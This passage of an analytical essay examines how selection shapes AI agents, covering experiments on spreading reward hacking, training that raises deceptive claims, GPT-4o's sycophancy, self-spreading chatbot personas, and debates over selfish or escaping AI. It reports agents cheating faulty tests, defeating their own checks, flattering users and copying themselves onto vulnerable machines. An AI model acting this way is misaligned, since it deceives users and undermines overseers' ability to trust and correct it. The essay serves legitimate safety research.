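- **An inherited method of self-modification.** The designers of the Darwin machine wrote its procedure for deciding what to change, and the agents couldn't alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the program that each agent inherits and edits.

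The method of self-modification is the most interesting of these for the question of what selection favours, because it solves no tasks itself and spreads only if the children it produces score well. In five runs of *Hyperagents*, the median accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers rose from 0 to 0.71, while a version with a frozen self-modification procedure stayed at 0. The zeros are misleading because the first agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. Better evidence comes from a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, where the evolved procedures produced much better graders and the original procedure produced little or no improvement. The main experiments prevented the agents from changing the rule for choosing parents, as Lenat eventually prevented Eurisko from changing its core.

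### Advice passed between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on cultural transmission, using models that are now two years old. The agents played a donor game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each round they met in random pairs, and the donor gave up some of its units while the recipient received twice that amount. Donors had information about the recipient's past behavior.

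The agents knew that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. After each generation, new agents replaced the rest, read the survivors' advice and wrote their own strategies. Selection was based on each agent's final holdings, averaged over two games so that no agent gained by happening to receive last. What was copied was, loosely, a strategy, but a new agent inherited only advice about it.

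Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. The game and the survival rule were the same for all three, so the rule alone doesn't determine which behavior spreads.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. Suppose the agents give away 40% of their units on average, and the surviving half give away 38%. Selection has then reduced generosity. But if the newcomers, after reading the advice, write strategies that give away 44%, the new average is 41%. Generosity has risen because of how the model rewrites advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes's design can't rule out this kind of bias. Its own experiment adds a control condition in which instructions pass between agents without selection.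 It also hides the market's rules from the agents, so they can't plan for them.

### Tournaments between strategies

Other researchers have asked language models for strategies and then simulated which ones would spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) divided a population of Kimi-K2 agents equally among three objectives and applied the replicator equation to their payoffs. One type was told only to maximise its payoff, one leaned towards cooperation, and one leaned towards deception. The plain payoff-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game, but the cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A likely reason is that a good cooperative strategy for the dilemma, such as copying the opponent's last move, takes only a few lines of code.

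Changing how long a game lasts can also change which strategies score well. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies, and varied the chance that a match ended after each round. With a 10% chance, a match lasts ten rounds on average, which gives agents time to return cooperation. With a 75% chance, the average is 1.3 rounds, so an agent that defects will often escape retaliation.

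The simulation in these tournaments copies whole strategies or agents. This makes the selection term easy to calculate, but it leaves out the rewriting that makes inheritance between language-model agents unusual.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up a habit from a teammate without being copied, deleted or retrained. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent could submit a correct solution and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making its code return whatever the faulty test expected.

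In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Once the record held a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so they spread an approach to the problem rather than a piece of text.

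To find out why, Vaid planted records that differed in one detail at a time. The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% |
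| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row is the clearest example of an implicit incentive in these experiments. The instructions still forbade cheating, but one sentence about how the check worked was enough to lead agents to cheat before any of them had an example to follow.

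Many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, so acceptance wasn't the only criterion. Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why changing it had such a large effect. They may also get a method from the record, since a cheat was the only code they could see that had passed every test. Both probably contribute. Adding a working cheat to a lone agent's problem, with no mention of a teammate, raised cheating from 4 agents in 60 to 12.

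The habit of cheating was only partly heritable, and most of it was lost when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record were given a second problem with an empty record. Of those that stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Of the fresh agents working from notes, 39% cheated.

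Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one example. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were planted to be always honest. On the first problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison isn't randomised, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted records are stronger evidence of cause. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

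In smaller teams, a warning in the team chat was less effective if it came after the record had marked a cheat as accepted. Despite the warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label.

Imitation can spread good solutions in the same way, but it can also reduce variety. In the tournaments of *CATArena* (2025), where agents could read one another's programs, weaker agents copied successful strategies and the population became more alike, leaving fewer differences for selection to act on.

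### Training on an audience's choices

Selection can also act on what a model writes and change its weights through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and another language model, playing 20 characters, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that the majority preferred and on the reasoning that had led to it. In a second version, the writing model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

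The instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. The criterion was the audience's choice, and the audience had no independent way to check a claim. The table shows results for the version that used comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the untrained model's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with deceptive or unsupported claims, before and after |
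|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

For sales, the last column counts pitches that a judging model labelled deceptive. One pitch praised a watch case's soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. For elections and social media, the column counts messages with numbers that weren't in the source. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common for both models but stayed below 2%.

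El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which look dramatic because the starting rates were low. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the paired headline figures also come from different models. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain in vote share was Llama's. The increase in disinformation came from Qwen trained without comments, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

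The results still mostly point in the same direction, with Llama's social media posts as the clear exception. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, deceptive sales pitches and populist language still increased. Invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So what training rewarded depended partly on who was choosing. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 56.2% of 925 choices, but that test measured persuasion, not whether anyone would have punished a false claim.

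It is less clear that the audience selected *for* falsehood. It may have favored concrete, vivid messages, and a model that writes more concretely may invent details. Researchers could test this by comparing how the audience responds to true and false versions of the same message. They could also train a control model on messages picked at random, because training a model on its own writing might increase invention without any selection. El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

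### Selection, or what the models already knew

Language models are trained on human writing, which is full of advice about reputation, competition and following colleagues. This makes their group behaviour harder to interpret than that of Ray's self-copying programs or Floreano's robots. An agent that knows the best half will survive can reason about survival from the first round, so its strategy may reflect what it learned about competition from that writing more than selection in earlier rounds.

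The same difficulty applies to Vaid's agents. Under Baum's broad definition, a cheat that recurs more often after acceptance has undergone selection. But each agent made its own decision after reading the record, and Vaid compares this to people who break a rule after seeing others get away with it. Some agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, so Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label. Those experiments show that acceptance affected the agents' choices, but not that a history of acceptance had built a lasting tendency to seek it. The clean second problem in the networks suggests that it had not.

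The runs were also short. Vallinder and Hughes followed ten generations, Vaid's networks ran for five rounds on a problem, and El and Zou went through their training data once. A rare variant with a small advantage would hardly have begun to spread in that time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by running simulations for 2,000 generations. The population inherits a choice of model and an attitude, selfish or collective, and the trade-off for the longer run is that both come from a fixed set of options.

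A model's training can outweigh the influence of its surroundings. Vaid gave several other models the record with an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% when the record contained no accepted cheat to 86% when it contained one. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

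## Observations of selection by users, developers and institutions

Vaid could plant an accepted cheat in one team's record and leave it out of another's. Nobody can do that to a profession or to the chatbot market, so evidence of selection outside experiments is usually a before-and-after comparison, with many other things changing in between. We can often still find out what the selectors wanted and what they could see. Muir wanted hens that stayed alive and laid eggs, and could count both, but most selectors have to rely on something that only tends to accompany what they want.

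### Laboratories that publish more

Universities want good research, but hiring committees find it easier to count papers. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that this causes poor methods to spread, even if no scientist cheats or thinks strategically. A laboratory whose methods produce many publishable results trains more students who go on to start laboratories, and other laboratories copy its methods. The laboratory is the interactor here, and its methods are the replicators.

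To check the logic, they built a model of 100 labs. Each has a power W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and puts in an effort e between 1 and 100. Effort slows a lab down, so in each step it starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e)

Effort also protects against error. The chance that a study of a false hypothesis comes out positive is

α = W/(1 + (1 − W)·e)

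In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, the model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab, which inherits the founding lab's methods with occasional small changes.

The table shows what these formulas imply for a lab that tests only new hypotheses, with W at 0.8.

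| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also makes more true discoveries per step, 0.08 compared with 0.05, but it publishes seven or eight false ones for every true one. In the simulations, labs started at an effort of 75, and effort fell while false discoveries rose.

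In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having labs replicate one another's findings slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. Replications were easy to publish and earned half the credit of a new finding. A lab whose finding failed a replication lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Effort still fell because some careless labs escaped the checks, and those labs had the most papers.

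One of the model's results about replication was wrong. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the model from its published description and compared the two versions. The original code always used the starting rate of replication instead of each lab's own rate, so a lab's inherited rate had no effect on its success. In the corrected model, replications grew to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps and then declined.

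The formulas explain both phases. Ignoring penalties, a careful lab earns an average of 0.125 from studying a new hypothesis and 0.5 from a replication, which journals publish whatever the result. At the lowest effort, a new hypothesis earns 0.68, more than a replication. Selection therefore favoured replication at first, especially careless replication, because quick replications earned as much as thorough ones. A rule meant to reward checking can thus also select for bad checking. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusion.

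### Fifty years of weak studies, then a change

Smaldino and McElreath's historical evidence concerns *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Jacob Cohen warned psychologists in 1962 that their studies had too little power. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and did not rise over the period, so a typical study would have missed such an effect about three times out of four.

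This is consistent with the argument but is only weak evidence for it. The model predicts a decline, but the record is flat. Researchers who misunderstood statistics, or who deliberately traded quality for volume, could have produced the same record. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they suspect a mixture.

Later work suggests that psychology has since improved. *Are most published research findings false?* (Schneck, 2023) analysed 35,515 psychology papers from 1975 to 2017 and found only a slight increase in statistical power. But *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* analysed 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the typical study in every branch of the field came to report markedly stronger results. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study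 Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* attributes this partly to larger samples.

From 2016, several journals also began requiring authors to justify their sample sizes, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*. The share of sampled articles that reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, rose from 10% in 2015–16 to 30% in 2020–21. The increase more likely came from existing researchers responding to the new rules, an ordinary incentive, than from selection among labs, because five years is very little time for careful labs to replace careless ones by training more students. Reporting a power analysis doesn't guarantee that a study had enough participants, so journals may still be rewarding studies that only appear large enough.

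### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing whatever users felt. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), describes how users' approval influenced both the training and the release of a model. During training, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before release, the company also let a small group of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released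 the model on the basis of the favourable numbers.

OpenAI wanted helpful answers and could see which answers people liked. People usually like helpful answers, but someone with a bad idea would also enjoy hearing that it's good. El and Zou's experiment had posed the same problem with simulated audiences, whereas OpenAI's users were real. The evidence about cause is weaker than in that experiment because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its data were. OpenAI said that these changes might have caused the problem in combination, and we have no version of the update that differed only in the ratings.

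The quick withdrawal counts in favour of human control, but users and staff noticed the flattery because it was blatant. A smaller shift toward flattery would also have raised ratings, and it's much less clear that anyone would have complained.

Users' approval can also help keep a whole model in service. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The people who protested were attached to how GPT-4o talked to them, so its manner is part of the reason it stayed available longer, though that doesn't mean it was trying to last.

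### Personas that travel as text

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that seemed to spread through their users. Lopez collected public posts, many of them on Reddit, by people who believed that a persona had awakened in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas often referred to spirals and used mystical language. Some users posted "seeds", passages that others could paste into a new chat to bring up a similar persona.

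If this is selection, the replicator is the seed text, because it stays on a web page after the chat ends, whereas the persona exists only while a model is producing it. Suppose that 30 readers try each posted seed and 2% of them post a version of their own. Each post then leads to 0.6 new posts on average, and the seed dies out. If a variant produces a persona that urges users to share it, and this raises the rate to 4%, each post leads to 1.2 new posts and the variant spreads, whether or not the persona wants to be copied.

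Lopez's evidence shows that people posted such texts and that some were written to recreate a persona, but it doesn't show that this selection happened. Lopez looked for striking cases, so we don't know how many seeds nobody tried, or how many people tried one and lost interest. The personas' resemblance is poor evidence of copying, because most of them came from the same model. Lopez also calls the personas "parasitic", which implies that they harm their users, but posts alone can't show whether a persona caused someone's troubles or attracted someone who already had them.

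A better test would give each fresh chat a real seed, a seed without the request to share, or unrelated mystical writing, and count how often each kind of text led to another post. Even an exact copy of a seed might stop working if the model changes, since its effect depends on the model.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will fill the world with selfish AI agents. He says AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and people copy some more than others. He also argues that evolution usually favours selfishness, and that the circumstances in which it favours altruism probably won't apply to advanced AI. On this view, even if some developers build considerate agents, less considerate ones will outcompete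 them.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it tends to win. The size of that advantage depends on enforcement. If a company gains 1 by breaking a rule and loses 20 if caught, it benefits from the illegal options only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%.

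Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, and says that it needs no selfish intent. That claim is fairly modest, and GPT-4o's flattery might fit this definition. But Hendrycks also predicts agents that manipulate their overseers and persuade them not to keep an off-switch. Showing that selection would produce such agents requires more evidence, because they would be pursuing goals.

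*The Selfish Machine*, in which Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, replies that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process with the right form, including dog breeding. But the paper argues that selfishness tends to result from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeders have made many dogs meek by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. *The Selfish Machine* uses Godfrey-Smith's account of clear and marginal Darwinian populations to classify AI development as a marginal case.

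On Boudry and Friederich's view, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if they lose that control. Not all biologists accept this definition. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species arose from varied relationships, not only human control. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality, as some people have bred dogs to fight.

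One answer to the worry about competition comes from the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and investigators study every accident. I'd add that this depends on crashes being hard to hide. Competition improves what customers and regulators can observe, so the example is less reassuring about faults they can't see.

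### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accepted much of this distinction. In their *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their *ecosystem* scenario, programs copy themselves in an open environment, and those best at it become more common. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheats and parasites, even when the programs are very simple, as in Ray's Tierra.

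HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that breeding AI systems isn't safe. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems escape, whereas selecting cattle for milk didn't help cattle escape. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The article therefore calls for human control over AI reproduction to be central and complete.

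Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The two sides disagree on several points.

An agent that is skilled at programming can use that skill to defeat the checks on itself, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming any harder to control, as Boudry points out, but skill at chess is useless for anything else. Boudry is right that people chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks, so it was a breeder's system and not a feral one. Even so, the people who controlled which agents reproduced rewarded one for something they didn't want.

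Müller and colleagues note that a company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, and that varied tastes make one type less likely to take over. I think this depends on how varied the tastes are. Dog owners wanted different dogs, but platforms that sell advertising all want attention, so their independent choices could still push in the same direction.

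Müller and colleagues say that AI systems can already deceive, which makes it harder for a breeder to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Boudry attributes most such behaviour to imitation of human writing. Selection would explain it only if deceptive systems had outcompeted honest ones over many generations, but developers train against deception when they notice it.

Boudry then condensed these objections for the journal that had published the original paper. Müller and two colleagues responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They concede that this isn't yet a result of evolution. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep competing for many rounds.

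Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry expects some to escape eventually but doubts they would end civilisation, because computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without either winning. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it.

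### What a breeder can see

In the July exchange, Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which they call *phenotypic* evaluation, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders also knew nothing about genetics and still got the dogs they wanted.

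The comparison with dogs breaks down because copies of an AI system share their faults. Suppose an AI system does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses will miss the fault 90% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If people then use the system a million times a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day. A dog that bites one visitor in 10,000 may never bite anyone, and if it does, the bite involves only that dog.

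The calculation also assumes that a test is a fair sample of ordinary use. Ofria's digital programs evolved to stop copying themselves on the inputs that appeared in his test, so repeating the test would never have caught them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair objection to stories about scheming, but it doesn't apply to Ofria's programs, which evaded his test without having any motives.

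Boudry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that machine-learning development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. Boudry adds that a deployed chatbot's success in misleading someone doesn't affect its future copies.

Drexler's point is a good reason to doubt that current training produces an instinct for self-preservation. When gradient descent adjusts a network, it doesn't keep or discard complete AIs. There are exceptions: population-based training does discard whole learners, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o because customers were attached to it. Developers can also train on ratings of deployed answers, so what a chatbot says today may affect its successor's habits. These pressures are still weak and indirect compared with those on a wild animal.

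The point is less reassuring about traits other than self-preservation. OpenAI's ratings acted on parameters, as Drexler says, and still produced flattery. So we could agree with Boudry that AI systems are domesticated, and with Drexler about what training selects, and still expect the people selecting these systems to get a lot of behavior that only looks right to them. Hendrycks listed this possibility in 2023, noting that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful.

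This matters more for some traits than for others. Developers can see whether code runs, and customers can see whether a chatbot is rude, but neither can easily see whether a model would behave the same way if nobody were checking. Boudry cites models' improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working, and it probably is working for the behaviour those tests cover.

### When a person and an AI would become one unit

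So far, people have selected among AI systems. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers whether selection could come to act on people and AI systems together. Biologists call such a change a *major transition in individuality*. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of a larger cell.

Rainey argues that the combination of human and AI must itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, and that some combinations must leave more descendants than others. On this view, close dependence isn't enough. Rainey applies this standard to three possible routes.

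1. An AI system persists and improves through retraining but doesn't reproduce. It can change which people do well, but the combination has no offspring. Rainey places today's language models roughly here.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form lasting partnerships with people, as separate species sometimes do.
3. Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The AI needn't enter anyone's DNA, because a reliable social rule of inheritance would be enough.

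The third route is Rainey's clearest candidate for a transition that begins inside one lineage. Lopez's personas don't meet the standard, even if their seeds spread. A seed can recreate the persona with a stranger, but it doesn't produce another pair that inherits the traits of the first user and persona together.

The business firm is Rainey's closest example to present life. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Suppose a firm put its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge into an AI system that others could copy to a new site. The copy would recruit staff there and run things in much the same way. The new firm would then resemble its parent in heritable ways, and competition could favour the kinds of firm that left the most descendants. Rainey expects such firms would hire and keep people partly for how well they complied with the AI's routines.

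Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and other observers are cautious about nearer-term signs of a transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that growing complexity and teams of cooperating agents resemble past transitions but also occur in ordinary evolution. To find out whether firms had begun the transition Rainey describes, researchers would have to trace which firms descended from which and measure whether the offspring resembled their parents more than they resembled other firms using the same AI product. Firms that bought the same model from the same supplier would look alike even if none had descended from another.
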